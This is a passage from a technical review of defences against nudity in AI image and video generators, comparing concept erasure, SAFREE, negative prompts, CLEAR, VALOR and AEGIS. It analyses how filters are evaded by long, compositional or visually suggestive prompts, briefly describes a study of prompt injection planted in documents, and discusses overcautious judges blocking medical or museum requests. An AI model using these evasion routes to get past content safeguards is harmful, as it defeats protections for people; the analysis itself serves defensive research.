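Ye and colleagues compared two defences that leave the generator's weights alone, negative prompts and SAFREE, with their own form of concept erasure. Their method adds small layers to the generator and trains them to replace its prediction for a nude scene with

$$v_{\text{neg}} = v(x_t, t) - \eta\,\bigl(v(x_t, c, t) - v(x_t, t)\bigr)$$

Here $v(x_t, c, t)$ is the prediction when the prompt contains nudity, $v(x_t, t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the usual guidance formula with the sign reversed, so a prompt that asks for nudity pushes the video away from nudity.

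Ye and colleagues tested the two sizes of CogVideoX with 100 detailed prompts and HunyuanVideo with 50. The comparison set is Ring-A-Bell, which they describe as short, stylised prompts for explicit artwork. They generated 49 frames per prompt and ran NudeNet on the frames. The table gives the nudity rate without a defence and the share of it that each defence removed, calculated from their published rates.

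| Generator and prompts | No defence | Negative prompt | SAFREE | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, detailed | 57.1% | 37% | 43% | 65% |
| CogVideoX-2B, Ring-A-Bell | 30.3% | 61% | 53% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-5B, detailed | 61.8% | 25% | 43% | 73% |
| CogVideoX-5B, Ring-A-Bell | 42.5% | 65% | 75% | 94% |
| HunyuanVideo, detailed | 78.1% | 29% | 38% | 84% |
| HunyuanVideo, Ring-A-Bell | 69.9% | 19% | 28% | 70% |

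On CogVideoX, negative prompts, SAFREE and concept erasure all removed a smaller share of the nudity when the prompts were detailed. The problem therefore also affects defences that don't act on text, such as concept erasure.

Ye and colleagues say that the advantage of their concept erasure method becomes more pronounced with longer and more detailed prompts. This is true in percentage points: on CogVideoX-5B, the nudity rate under concept erasure was 19 points lower than under SAFREE for the detailed prompts and 8 points lower for Ring-A-Bell. But the detailed prompts also produced more nudity to begin with, which left room for a larger gap. The proportional advantage was smaller on the detailed prompts, where concept erasure left 47% as much nudity as SAFREE, compared with 26% on Ring-A-Bell. CogVideoX-2B shows the same reversal, with 61% and 49%.

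The paper gives no token counts, only two example prompts for each format. The CogVideoX examples have 73 and 87 words, or roughly 85 and 100 CLIP tokens. The HunyuanVideo examples have only 13 and 16 words, so the "detailed" prompts for that generator may not have been long. On HunyuanVideo, every defence did better on the detailed prompts than on Ring-A-Bell, the reverse of the CogVideoX result. This is consistent with length causing the trouble on CogVideoX, but the generator and the content of the prompts also changed.

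Explicitness also varied along with length. One of the two long CogVideoX examples mentions nudity openly, while the other only implies it by describing an intimate scene. If a defence failed on the second, the cause could have been the prompt's length or its indirect wording.

Concept erasure had a further advantage in this test because Ye and colleagues trained it on prompts written with the same kind of language-model expansion. Without those prompts in training, the nudity rate on HunyuanVideo was 50.7% instead of 12.7%, slightly worse than SAFREE's 48.4%. They saw the same problem with harmless concepts. After ordinary erasure of "beagle dog", a generator could still draw beagles if the prompt placed the dog on a grassy lawn. Concept erasure therefore seems to handle detailed prompts only if its developers train it on them. It does work somewhat on other styles of prompt, since it also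 removed more than 80% of NudeNet's detections on explicit prompts written by people.

A separate test with detailed prompts for ten kinds of object gave the same ranking. A classifier recognised the target object in 78% of frames from the undefended CogVideoX-2B, 51% with a negative prompt, 38% with SAFREE and 8% after concept erasure. All three defences also made the model worse at generating other objects, for which the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with a negative prompt, 53% with SAFREE and 54% after erasure. The test did not include short prompts for comparison.

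The results for SAFREE on HunyuanVideo are weaker evidence about SAFREE itself, because Ye and colleagues had to adapt it to that generator. Their version checks the prompt using an average over its tokens, the calculation most vulnerable to dilution. It also damaged the output for harmless prompts. On prompts for everyday objects, the score for drawing the right object fell from 88.6 to 48.5, and some videos showed people instead of the object.

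Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The 49 frames of each video resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to 100 (the number of prompts) than to 4,900 (the number of frames). For HunyuanVideo, it is half that.

### A text-based defence that held up better

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, used prompts from the same benchmark to test a defence called CLEAR. CLEAR changes the vectors inside the text encoder and leaves the video model's weights unchanged, so it is an embedding-level defence, although the paper describes it as concept erasure. It is similar to the embedding sanitiser but acts partway through the encoder instead of after it.

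CLEAR first breaks the vector $h$ at one layer into a large number of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. The network that does this, a sparse autoencoder, has 131,072 features. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the unwanted concept. Features that are active on the harmless prompts get a low weight, and CLEAR subtracts the rest:

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{f_i^{\text{harmless}}}{\max_k f_k^{\text{harmless}}}, \qquad h' = h - \gamma\, W(f \odot m)$$

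Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $m_i$ is its weight, $W$ turns features back into an ordinary vector, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its weight.

The formula suggests that CLEAR is more likely to remove harmless details from long prompts, because a longer description has more chances to include something that the training prompts lacked. For example, a feature for marble plinths, which have nothing to do with nudity, would get a weight close to 1 if plinths seldom appeared in the harmless training prompts. CLEAR would then subtract the plinth along with the nudity.

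For nudity, CLEAR's search selected layer 18 of the 24 in a T5-type encoder. Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each layer to separate prompts with and without nudity. The error rate fell from 4.5% in the first layer to about 0.5% in the last few. Wang and colleagues' AEIOU also did better on the later layers of T5, which gives some independent support for this pattern.

The table shows the nudity rates for two generators. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the videos from Wan2.2-5B match their prompts.

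| Defence | Nudity rate, Wan2.2-5B | Nudity rate, CogVideoX-2B | Match with prompt, Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 56.1% | 0.231 |
| Negative prompt | 55.5% | 42.8% | 0.237 |
| SAFREE | 48.7% | 35.2% | 0.217 |
| T2VUnlearning | 18.6% | 19.6% | 0.217 |
| CLEAR | 11.1% | 14.6% | 0.175 |

The CogVideoX-2B column nearly matches the earlier results of Ye and colleagues, who found 57.1% without a defence, 32.4% with SAFREE and 19.7% with their own method. The negative prompt did worse in the second study, at 42.8% against 36.0% in the first. A different team ran the second comparison, so careless set-up by a competitor probably doesn't explain why SAFREE and negative prompts are weak on this set. But both studies used prompts from the same benchmark, so their agreement is little evidence of how the defences would do on other long prompts.

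CLEAR's low nudity rates are evidence that a defence can cope with detailed prompts without changing the generator's weights. However, its videos matched their prompts less well. Some loss is unavoidable when the prompt asks for nudity, but T2VUnlearning removed most of the nudity with a much smaller loss. CLEAR's results also depend heavily on its strength, $\gamma$. At 10, the setting in the table, the nudity rate was 11.1%. At 8, the rate was 28.4% and the match score was 0.194, both worse than T2VUnlearning's. At 12, the rate fell to 3.2%, but the match score dropped to 0.093. One table in the paper lists a rate of 32.9% for layer 18, three times the main result, possibly because that test used a lower strength.

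Xie and colleagues also tested CLEAR on Ring-A-Bell, where it removed 63% of the nudity on Wan2.2-5B and 30% on CogVideoX-2B, compared with 84% and 74% on the main set of detailed prompts. SAFREE, by contrast, worked better on Ring-A-Bell than on the detailed prompts when tested on CogVideoX-2B. If prompt length alone explained these results, both filters would have changed in the same direction. Xie and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell prompts as evoking a concept without naming it, which may affect CLEAR more than prompt length does.

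### From video to images

The text encoders are the best reason to expect these results to carry over. CLEAR acts on a T5-type encoder, and the image generator FLUX.1 uses T5 together with CLIP. CLEAR lowered the nudity rate from 74.0% to 18.0% on FLUX.1-dev, and from 70.4% to 12.9% on a video generator with a CLIP encoder. These tests show that the method transfers, but they don't show how prompt detail affects it, because neither included other defences or separated prompts by length.

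The video nudity rates can't be converted to rates for image generators. A rate of 11% could mean that 11 videos in 100 show nudity throughout, or that every video shows it in about five of its 49 frames. Those are very different results for a service, and only the first has an equivalent for an image generator.

Of the two simpler defences, SAFREE did better than a negative prompt on all three video generators with detailed prompts, but worse on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on FLUX.1-dev with all 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet detected 605 exposed body parts without a defence, 440 with SAFREE (27% fewer) and 163 with a negative prompt (73% fewer). Zhang and colleagues attribute SAFREE's weakness to its reliance on CLIP's embedding space, which covers only part of what FLUX.1 receives. Their own method,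 which corrects the generator's predictions at each step, left 146 detections.

They also report results for three versions of Ring-A-Bell on FLUX.1-dev, labelled 16, 38 and 77. The labels are probably token counts. If so, this is the closest test here of how prompt length affects an image generator. ESD, a form of concept erasure, let through 61%, 57% and 64% of the prompts in the three versions, and the method of Zhang and colleagues let through 5%, 16% and 9%. Neither method's percentage rises or falls steadily with length. The percentages are consistent with 95 prompts per version. These are adversarial prompts, so the additional tokens don't describe ordinary scenery, and the test included no text-based defence.

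### Why negative prompts can fail on short requests

According to Zhang and colleagues, negative prompts are weakest when the request is short and explicit, almost the opposite of what the CogVideoX results suggest. Their argument rests on how a negative prompt enters the generator. It takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

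Here $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the noise estimate for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$ is the estimate for the negative prompt, and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose both prompts are the single word "nudity". The two estimates are then equal, so the bracket is zero and $\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ whatever the value of $w$. The generator follows the user's request without amplifying it.

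A toy model extends this to longer prompts. Assume that a noise estimate is the sum of a base $b$, a nudity component $n$ and a scenery component $s$. The negative prompt gives $b + n$. The user's prompt gives $b + an + s$, where $a$ measures how strongly it asks for nudity. Then

$$\hat{\epsilon} = b + \bigl(wa - (w-1)\bigr)\,n + ws$$

With $w = 7.5$ and an openly explicit request ($a = 1$), the negative prompt reduces the weight of the nudity component from 7.5 to 1, so it reduces the nudity without removing it. The weight reaches zero at $a = 0.87$. At $a = 0.5$ it is $-2.75$, so the generator steers away from nudity. If scenery weakens the nudity component of the user's prompt, a negative prompt should therefore suppress nudity more easily in a long request than in a short one. Real estimates don't add up this neatly, but the model shows why dilution doesn't necessarily harm every defence.

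Zhang and colleagues tested their claim on objects, not on nudity. They used short prompts that named one of 12 objects and put the same object in the negative prompt. A classifier still recognised the object in 82.9% of the images, compared with 88.3% when there was no defence. Recognition of other objects fell to 71.7%, so the negative prompt did more damage to the objects it should have left alone. (The discussion in the paper seems to swap these two measures, but the table is clear.)

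The test supports the formula, and so does the good result on I2P, where most prompts have no explicit keywords and should produce estimates unlike that for the negative prompt. The formula could also explain part of the CogVideoX results. If the Ring-A-Bell prompts evoke nudity indirectly, while many of the detailed prompts name it, negative prompts should work better on Ring-A-Bell regardless of prompt length. But explicitness is at best a partial explanation, because with HunyuanVideo the negative prompt removed more nudity on its short, explicit example prompts (29%) than on Ring-A-Bell (19%).

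### Other things that change with length

An encoder's token limit can make a defence look better than it is. The longer of the two CogVideoX examples has about 100 CLIP tokens, and its most explicit wording is in the last sentence, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 would cut off. If the image then came out less explicit, a careless tester might attribute this to the defence.

Generators also leave out things that long prompts ask for, even when the prompts fit within the limit. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on 600 prompts for infographics, ranging from tens to several thousand tokens. A multimodal language model checked each image against about nine yes-or-no questions. The best generator, Nanobanana-Pro, satisfied 90% of the requirements, but only 49% of its images satisfied all of them. FLUX.1-dev satisfied 10% of the requirements and produced no fully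 correct image. On average, the ten generators did worst at including every item of data, which they did 21% of the time.

Besides having long prompts, infographics are difficult because they need legible text and exact proportions, which a museum scene does not need. Still, a generator that omits items from a long list could also omit the one phrase about nudity, which would lower the nudity rate even with no defence in place.

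A test has to run the undefended generator at every prompt length, because length can change the nudity rate even without a defence. Suppose a set of short prompts gives a nudity rate of 60% without a defence and 20% with one, while the long versions give 40% and 20%. The defence removed two-thirds of the nudity with the short prompts but only half with the long ones. The defended rates alone, both 20%, would not show this difference.

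### How to isolate the effect of length

A test from a different field shows how to hold the request constant. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) studied chatbots that consult documents before they answer. They examined whether defences against instructions that attackers plant in those documents get worse as the documents get longer. Their dataset, LC-Inj-SQuAD, has a short and a long version of every example.

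Phan and colleagues began with 900 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, found the sentence with the answer and checked that it was enough to answer the question. The model then expanded the text before and after that sentence to between 1,500 and 2,000 words each. The new text had to stay on the same topic and could not mention the answer. The researchers then put the original sentence back between the two expanded parts. They kept the 694 examples that passed every step, which averaged 4,032 words, and ran each defence on both the long versions and the short originals. They report that existing defences lost accuracy or security on the long versions, while their own remained stable.

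The short passages came from an existing dataset, but a language model wrote nearly all of the long ones, so style changed along with length. This flaw would matter for nudity filters, since HyPE and similar detectors may flag a prompt just because its style is unfamiliar. The same language model could write both the short and long versions to avoid this problem.

A version for nudity would start with short prompts, keep the phrase that requests nudity word for word, and add scenery in steps, for instance to 25, 50, 75, 150 and 300 tokens. The scenery would have to avoid mentioning bodies or clothing, because adding a winter coat, for example, would change the request. Placing the phrase at the beginning of some prompts and near the end of others would show whether position matters. Researchers would also need to expand harmless prompts, such as the one about nude lipstick, in the same way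 to measure false alarms at each length.

Such a test could separate causes that existing results do not distinguish. If a CLIP-based detector's recall fell gradually between 25 and 75 tokens, dilution would be the likely cause. If recall stayed level up to 75 tokens and then fell sharply, but only for prompts with the phrase near the end, the cause would be the token limit. If the undefended generator also stopped producing nudity at that point, the missed prompts would do little harm on that generator, though they could still do harm on one with a longer limit.

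## Tests of prompts that imply nudity through combination

A compositional prompt can get past a filter even when it is well within the encoder's token limit. None of the main studies of indirect prompts directly measures this for nudity. The closest studies cover acts in unsuitable places, harmless descriptions of things that look like nudity, and harmless objects that together make an offensive picture.

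### Four kinds of indirectness

People use "indirect" for prompts that work in quite different ways, and each way requires a filter to know something different.

| Kind | Abstract form | What a filter has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A is another word for nudity | What A means |
| Visual resemblance | A means something harmless, but a picture of A looks like nudity | What the generator draws for A |
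| Implication from context | A doesn't mention nudity, but people in situation A are usually unclothed | What normally happens in A |
| Composition | A is safe and B is safe, but A with B is not | What A and B mean together |

Synonyms are the easiest kind of indirect wording to filter. Liu and colleagues found that they defeat keyword lists, but a classifier that has learned what words mean can catch them. Recognizing implied nudity requires some knowledge of the world, but a filter can still attach that knowledge to a single phrase, so a long enough list of phrases would catch much of it.

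Prompts that rely on visual resemblance are harder to filter because a careful reader could correctly judge the text harmless and still be wrong about the image. Prompts that rely on composition contain no single phrase that a blocklist could catch. One prompt can also combine several of these techniques, which makes it difficult to attribute test results to any one of them.

### Why judging the parts separately fails

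Suppose a filter scores each concept in a prompt and blocks the prompt if the highest score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the filter allows concepts A and B separately, neither score exceeds $\tau$, so it also allows them together. The developers could raise A's score above $\tau$ to block the pair, but the filter would then block every other prompt containing A.

Adding the scores catches some pairs but can't work in general. Suppose that A with B and C with D are unsafe, while A with D and C with B are safe. The filter would need

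$$s(A)+s(B)>\tau,\quad s(C)+s(D)>\tau,\quad s(A)+s(D)\le\tau,\quad s(C)+s(B)\le\tau$$

The first two conditions imply that the four scores add up to more than $2\tau$, and the last two imply that they add up to at most $2\tau$, so no set of scores can satisfy all four conditions. Adding a fixed score for each part of a prompt therefore can't always identify which combinations imply nudity.

A filter therefore needs a way to make the effect of A depend on B. A text encoder's attention can in principle do this, even though CLIP handles relations poorly, but the filter must still learn which combinations are unsafe.

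The simplest solution is a list of forbidden pairs. With $n$ concepts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 concepts give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 concepts give 499,500. If the unsafe meaning needs three parts, 100 concepts give 161,700 combinations. Most will be harmless, but someone has to identify the ones that are not. A pair rule also checks only whether both concepts are present, so it would block a prompt that mentions them in unrelated sentences.

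### VALOR's three checks

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes VALOR, a system that puts three checks in front of a language model that rewrites prompts. The first looks for exact matches with a list of more than 150 sensitive words. The second turns the prompt into a vector and flags the prompt if the vector's cosine similarity to that of any known unsafe phrase is above 0.32.

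The third check uses a list $L$ of sensitive places and a list $A$ of inappropriate acts. It flags the prompt only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\max_{\ell\in L}\cos\bigl(f(p),f(\ell)\bigr)>\tau_v \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a\in A}\cos\bigl(f(p),f(a)\bigr)>\tau_v$$

This lets VALOR flag a combination of individually acceptable parts, such as a stall that sells goods in a cemetery.

Crossing two lists also saves a lot of work, since VALOR's more than 200 places and about 43 acts give over 8,600 pairs from roughly 250 entries. But the rule treats every listed act as wrong in every listed place. "Hospital" is on one list and "drug" is on the other, so a prompt about a nurse preparing a drug in a hospital could trigger it. The developers also have to think of each concept in advance. If A and B are harmless objects that don't resemble any listed place or act, the third check has nothing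 to compare them with.

For nudity, the third check adds little even when it works. The list of acts includes nudity itself, and several of its explicit terms are also on the word list. The check can therefore recognise nudity in a place where it would be particularly offensive, which is different from recognising nudity that no part of the prompt mentions.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on Value-412, their own set of 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places, about 63% of them unsafe. They also removed one check at a time:

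| Version | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| Without the word list | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Without similarity to unsafe phrases | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Without the place-and-act rule | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| No checks, every prompt rewritten | 0% | 100% |

Removing the place-and-act rule raised the miss rate by only 1.5 percentage points, or about four of 259 unsafe prompts, on a set designed for this kind of problem. Removing the comparison with unsafe phrases had a larger effect. VALOR flags a prompt if any check fires, so removing a check should never produce more false alarms, yet removing the place-and-act rule raised the false alarm rate from 6.5% to 8.5%. Chance or some step outside the published formula must have affected the results by about as much as the rule appears to.

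### What VALOR does with a flagged prompt

VALOR first checks whether the prompt forbids something unsafe rather than requesting it. A grammatical parser looks for words such as "forbidden" or "not" that apply to an unsafe concept. If it finds one, the language model turns the prompt into a request for a prohibition sign. This sensibly avoids the problem that Gautam and colleagues found, since the generator no longer has to process the negation.

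For other flagged prompts, the language model writes a safe version that keeps as much of the request as possible, following instructions that depend on which check flagged the prompt. If an image checker rejects the resulting picture, VALOR adds a request for an illustration style and tries again.

On sexual prompts from I2P, 92.7% of VALOR's images passed Stable Diffusion's image checker, compared with 92.2% for SAFREE and 67.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a defence. Another table in the paper lists 100% for VALOR on what appears to be the same test. The gap between VALOR and SAFREE was larger when measured with NudeNet, with VALOR removing 94.8% of harmful content and SAFREE 81.4%. VALOR has an advantage because it can check an image and regenerate it. If it used Stable Diffusion's checker for that step, the pass rate is also partly circular.

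The language model could in principle interpret a combination that the lists don't cover, but VALOR calls it only after one of the three checks has flagged the prompt. A compositional prompt made of unlisted parts goes straight to the generator, and only the image checker can then detect the nudity.

### Harmless text that leads to an unsafe picture

In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study what they call visual synonyms, harmless descriptions of things that look like nudity or violence when the generator draws them. These prompts rely on visual resemblance, so they are not strictly tests of combination. The researchers' defence, also called AEGIS, acts inside the image model, but they compared it with several text-based defences.

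They explain the problem with three prompts: a visual synonym $x$, a similar harmless prompt $h$ and an explicit prompt $u$. If $E$ is the text encoder, then for some positive $\delta$,

$$\cos\bigl(E(x),E(h)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(E(x),E(u)\bigr)\ge\delta$$

The encoder places the visual synonym closer to the harmless prompt than to the explicit one, so a filter that compares embeddings is unlikely to flag it. Huang and colleagues then tracked the image model's internal state as it generated the image. At first the state resembled that for a harmless prompt, but in the middle steps it moved towards that for an explicit one. This suggests that much of the unsafe meaning emerges only during generation.

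AEGIS looks for the attention heads in which this happens. It compares each head's output $v$ with the output $a$ that the same head gives for a fixed reference prompt about a nude person. A simple classifier, fitted on 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts, picks out the heads whose similarity to the reference best separates the two groups. For nudity, AEGIS then changes 9% of the heads by pushing their outputs away from the reference:

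$$v' = v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \omega=\min\Bigl(1,\max\bigl(0,\tfrac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The factor $\omega$ is meant to protect harmless pictures by weakening the push when the similarity is low. But Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so a cosine of only 0.01 already triggers the full push, and in practice the push is almost always either off or at full strength. With $\alpha = 6$, the full push is six times as long as the original output.

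### How text-based defences did on visual synonyms

For the test, a language model rewrote openly unsafe prompts to produce 89 visual synonyms for nudity. Huang and colleagues report that 98% of the images from undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe, but they count an image as unsafe even if NudeNet detects only a bare foot or armpit.

Their detailed counts allow a stricter comparison. Each cell below gives the total number of detections, then the number excluding bellies, feet, armpits and male chests. AdvUnlearn is a defence that retrains the text encoder on adversarial prompts.

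| Defence | I2P (300 prompts) | Visual synonyms (89) | Ring-A-Bell (95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313 / 148 | 252 / 116 | 348 / 181 |
| Safe-CLIP | 177 / 86 | 124 / 52 | 194 / 91 |
| SAFREE | 68 / 19 | 78 / 26 | 236 / 115 |
| AdvUnlearn | 11 / 2 | 26 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| AEGIS | 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 11 / 7 |

By the stricter count, the text-based defences did better on visual synonyms than Huang and colleagues' account would suggest. Safe-CLIP removed 55% of the detections, SAFREE 78% and AdvUnlearn 95%. Defences that act on the embedding should have had almost no effect if the text contained no sign of nudity. Safe-CLIP removed a larger share than it did on I2P (42%). SAFREE did somewhat worse than on I2P, and much worse on Ring-A-Bell, where it removed only 36%.

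One possible reason is that the language model replaced only the words it considered unsafe. The rest of each sentence came from an unsafe prompt and may still have described a suggestive scene. The words affect the picture only through the embedding, so the embedding must also contain something that leads the image model to draw nudity. A defence could learn to recognise this even if the text seems harmless to a person.

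Huang and colleagues also retrained AdvUnlearn with visual synonyms, and attackers' success rate on the nudity set fell from 17% to zero, below the 3.4% for AEGIS. They say that such retraining clearly worsens harmless pictures, but by their own figures AdvUnlearn's harmless pictures improved on both measures, as the CLIP score rose from 28.80 to 29.59 and the FID fell from 77.37 to 70.24. The table should be read with some caution because it gives exactly the same three values for two different defences on two different tasks. If the AdvUnlearn figures are right, a text encoder can learn to handle visual synonyms when its training includes examples of them, though the figures don't show how it would handle a new kind of resemblance.

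AEGIS was much weaker on FLUX.1, where 40% of the images for visual synonyms were unsafe by the broad definition, compared with 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate on FLUX.1 was 85% without a defence, 82% with DES and 67% with a negative prompt. On I2P, DES lowered the rate only from 37% to 34%, although its developers had reported an attack success rate of 9.47% on FLUX.1. The defended and undefended rates may not be directly comparable, because nearly all the defended percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 67, while the undefended ones fit the full sets of 89, 95 and 300 prompts.

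Huang and colleagues also checked whether AEGIS damages harmless pictures of things that look somewhat like bare skin. They used only five such prompts for nudity, and the CLIP score was higher with AEGIS (35.32) than with no defence (33.12). The difference more likely reflects the tiny sample than a real improvement, so anyone who relies on such pictures, such as an underwear retailer, would need a much larger test.

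### Combinations with a harmful social meaning

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, test composition proper. They call the problem multi-concept compositional unsafety. For two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $F = 1$ for safe and $F = 0$ for unsafe, the definition is

$$F(v_1)=1,\qquad F(v_2)=1,\qquad F\bigl(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\bigr)=0$$

where $G(v_1\oplus v_2)$ is the picture that the generator makes from both. An image counts as a failure only if both concepts appear in it and it conveys the unsafe meaning. A generator therefore gets no blame for an unrelated unsafe picture.

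The TwoHamsters test set covers 51 pairs of concepts. It includes 5,851 prompts that combine both concepts in a pair and 11,702 that contain only one. A language model wrote the prompts, mostly within CLIP's 77-token limit, and three people checked the results. The unsafe meaning usually depends on culture, as when two ordinary objects together insult a religion.

Nudity plays almost no part in TwoHamsters. Five of the 51 pairs concern sexual exploitation or adult content, and Zhang and colleagues note that the unsafe images often contain no explicit nudity. Stable Diffusion's image checker, which looks only for nudity, caught none of them, and another detector for sexual images caught 0.6%. The study is evidence that filters have trouble with combinations, but it doesn't measure how often a combination produces a naked body. Running NudeNet on images of each concept alone and of the two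 together would measure that, and the benchmark's paired structure would suit such a test well.

The generators' results show how easily incompetence can pass for safety:

| Generator | Both concepts drawn | Unsafe when both drawn | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
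| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 95.8% | 84.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks much safer than FLUX.1 overall, mainly because it left out one or both concepts in half of its pictures. FLUX.1 nearly always drew both, partly because Zhang and colleagues had used it to discard prompts that didn't produce the intended concepts. The result for GPT-image-2, a commercial generator from OpenAI, comes from a smaller set of 510 prompts.

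For nudity, the same effect would make compositional prompts more dangerous as generators improve.

### Filters and erasure on unsafe pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested one filter that reads only the prompt, a classifier they call NSFW-T. It caught 83% of the unsafe combinations, while the best image filter caught 53%. But its published recall, precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe items. NSFW-Classifier blocked a similar share of COCO captions in the earlier tests. The language model that wrote the prompts had instructions to bring out the unsafe meaning, so some of the wording may have hinted at that meaning more than a user's would.

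Training on unsafe combinations helped in an experiment with detectors that judge images rather than text. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21% to 91% when the training and test prompts covered the same pairs, but only to 68% on pairs it had not seen. PerspectiveVision's recall rose from 25% to 85% and 70%, respectively. Recall on new pairs was still far above where both detectors started, so they learned something more general than a list of pairs, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop. MultiHeaded's gain came with false alarms, since its scores imply that about half of its unsafe verdicts on new pairs were wrong.

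Concept erasure is difficult here because both concepts are legitimate and users may want either of them. On ten concept pairs in SDXL, the most effective method reduced unsafe images from 77% to 55%, largely by preventing the two concepts from appearing together. When both did appear, the image was still unsafe 87% of the time, compared with 94% before. The model's ability to draw unrelated concepts fell from 89% to 71%. A negative prompt did about the same damage to unrelated concepts and left 66% of images unsafe.

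### Can a language model judge the whole prompt?

A language model that reads the entire prompt avoids the main weakness of scoring words separately, because it can consider how the words relate to each other. It can also use general knowledge that no list of word pairs could contain. No study described so far measures how well this works on prompts that imply nudity through combination, but a similar test has been done with images.

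Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected sets of images that are harmless individually but imply something harmful together. Sexual content accounts for 8% of the unsafe sets. The test used 287 unsafe and 287 safe sets. Ordinary moderation services accept one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single picture for them. They gave the general-purpose models each set both as separate images and as a merged picture.

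| Judge | Merged: unsafe caught / safe passed | Separate: unsafe caught / safe passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16% / 97% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% / 90% | 76% / 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% / 90% | 86% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% / 91% | 94% / 67% |
| MiShield-8B | – | 92% / 90% |

The general-purpose models did far better than the moderation service, which supports the idea that judging combinations requires broad knowledge. Their scores are probably somewhat too high, though, because Lv and colleagues used the same three models to help label the data and accepted automatic labels only when all three agreed. MiShield-8B, a much smaller model they trained for this task, had the best balance. They found that it was weaker on sexual content than on weapons or drugs, because suggestive pictures resemble ordinary fashion and social scenes.

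When given separate images, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the unsafe sets but rejected a third of the safe ones. If it judged prompts at those rates, and 1% of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, it would catch 94 unsafe prompts and block about 3,240 harmless ones. The safe sets in this test were designed to trigger false alarms, so a real service should have fewer of them. It would still need far fewer to use such a judge on every request.

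VALOR's language models added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt on average. The slowest one raised the time Stable Diffusion 1.4 took to make a picture from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds, but added only 6% to the 35 seconds that Stable Diffusion 3.5 already took. A smaller model doesn't necessarily save time. The smallest one that Zhao and colleagues tried, with 1.8 billion parameters, was slower than one of the 7-billion-parameter models, and it missed about a third of the unsafe prompts in their test of ambiguous intentions.

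Services could reduce the average delay by sending only suspicious prompts to the language model, as VALOR does. This works for explicit prompts, but a lightweight first filter will not flag compositional ones, so the language model has to check every prompt to catch them.

How many legitimate requests for art, medical or educational pictures such a judge would block is much less clear. Zhao and colleagues' test of ambiguous intentions includes health warnings and history lessons, and VALOR's false positive rate on it was at most 2% with the language model DeepSeek. But a poster against drug abuse can be made without nudity, so this result may not apply to anatomical drawings, which need it. VALOR's word list includes "breasts" and "genitals", and its rewriting instructions call for removing all nudity. A doctor who asked for a diagram of a breast examination would therefore probably get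 one that doesn't show the bare breast.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a model to judge the prompt together with the generated image. The instructions for producing the model's training examples describe an "extremely conservative" judge with zero tolerance for questionable content. A model trained on such examples may learn to rewrite a museum's request for a classical nude even if it correctly identifies the statue as art.

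A judge that looks at the image can detect visual resemblance that isn't apparent from the text alone. But the service must generate the image before the judge can decide, which gives up the text filter's main advantages: lower cost and preventing unsafe images from being made.

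## How far the test sets and nudity measures can be trusted

Many of the tests described so far took their sexual prompts from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that users had posted on Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated pictures. I2P sorts the prompts into seven kinds of unsafe content, but Zhang and colleagues, who built T2I-RiskyPrompt, list it among the datasets whose labels nobody checked by hand. When Jin, Weng and colleagues had human annotators relabel the prompts for *JailbreakDiffBench*, the annotators counted only 122 (2.6%) as sexual, compared with 17.7% under the original labels. They judged 36.3% safe or irrelevant and put another 35.1% under copyright infringement, which I2P does not cover.

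The figure of 122 probably understates how many of the prompts lead to nudity. The new category counts add up to 4,703, so each prompt got a single label, and a request for a nude in the style of a living painter may have been labelled copyright. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 854 sexual prompts from I2P to FLUX.1-dev without a defence, and NudeNet found exposed body parts in 207 of the images. Many I2P prompts therefore seem to produce nudity without clearly asking for it.

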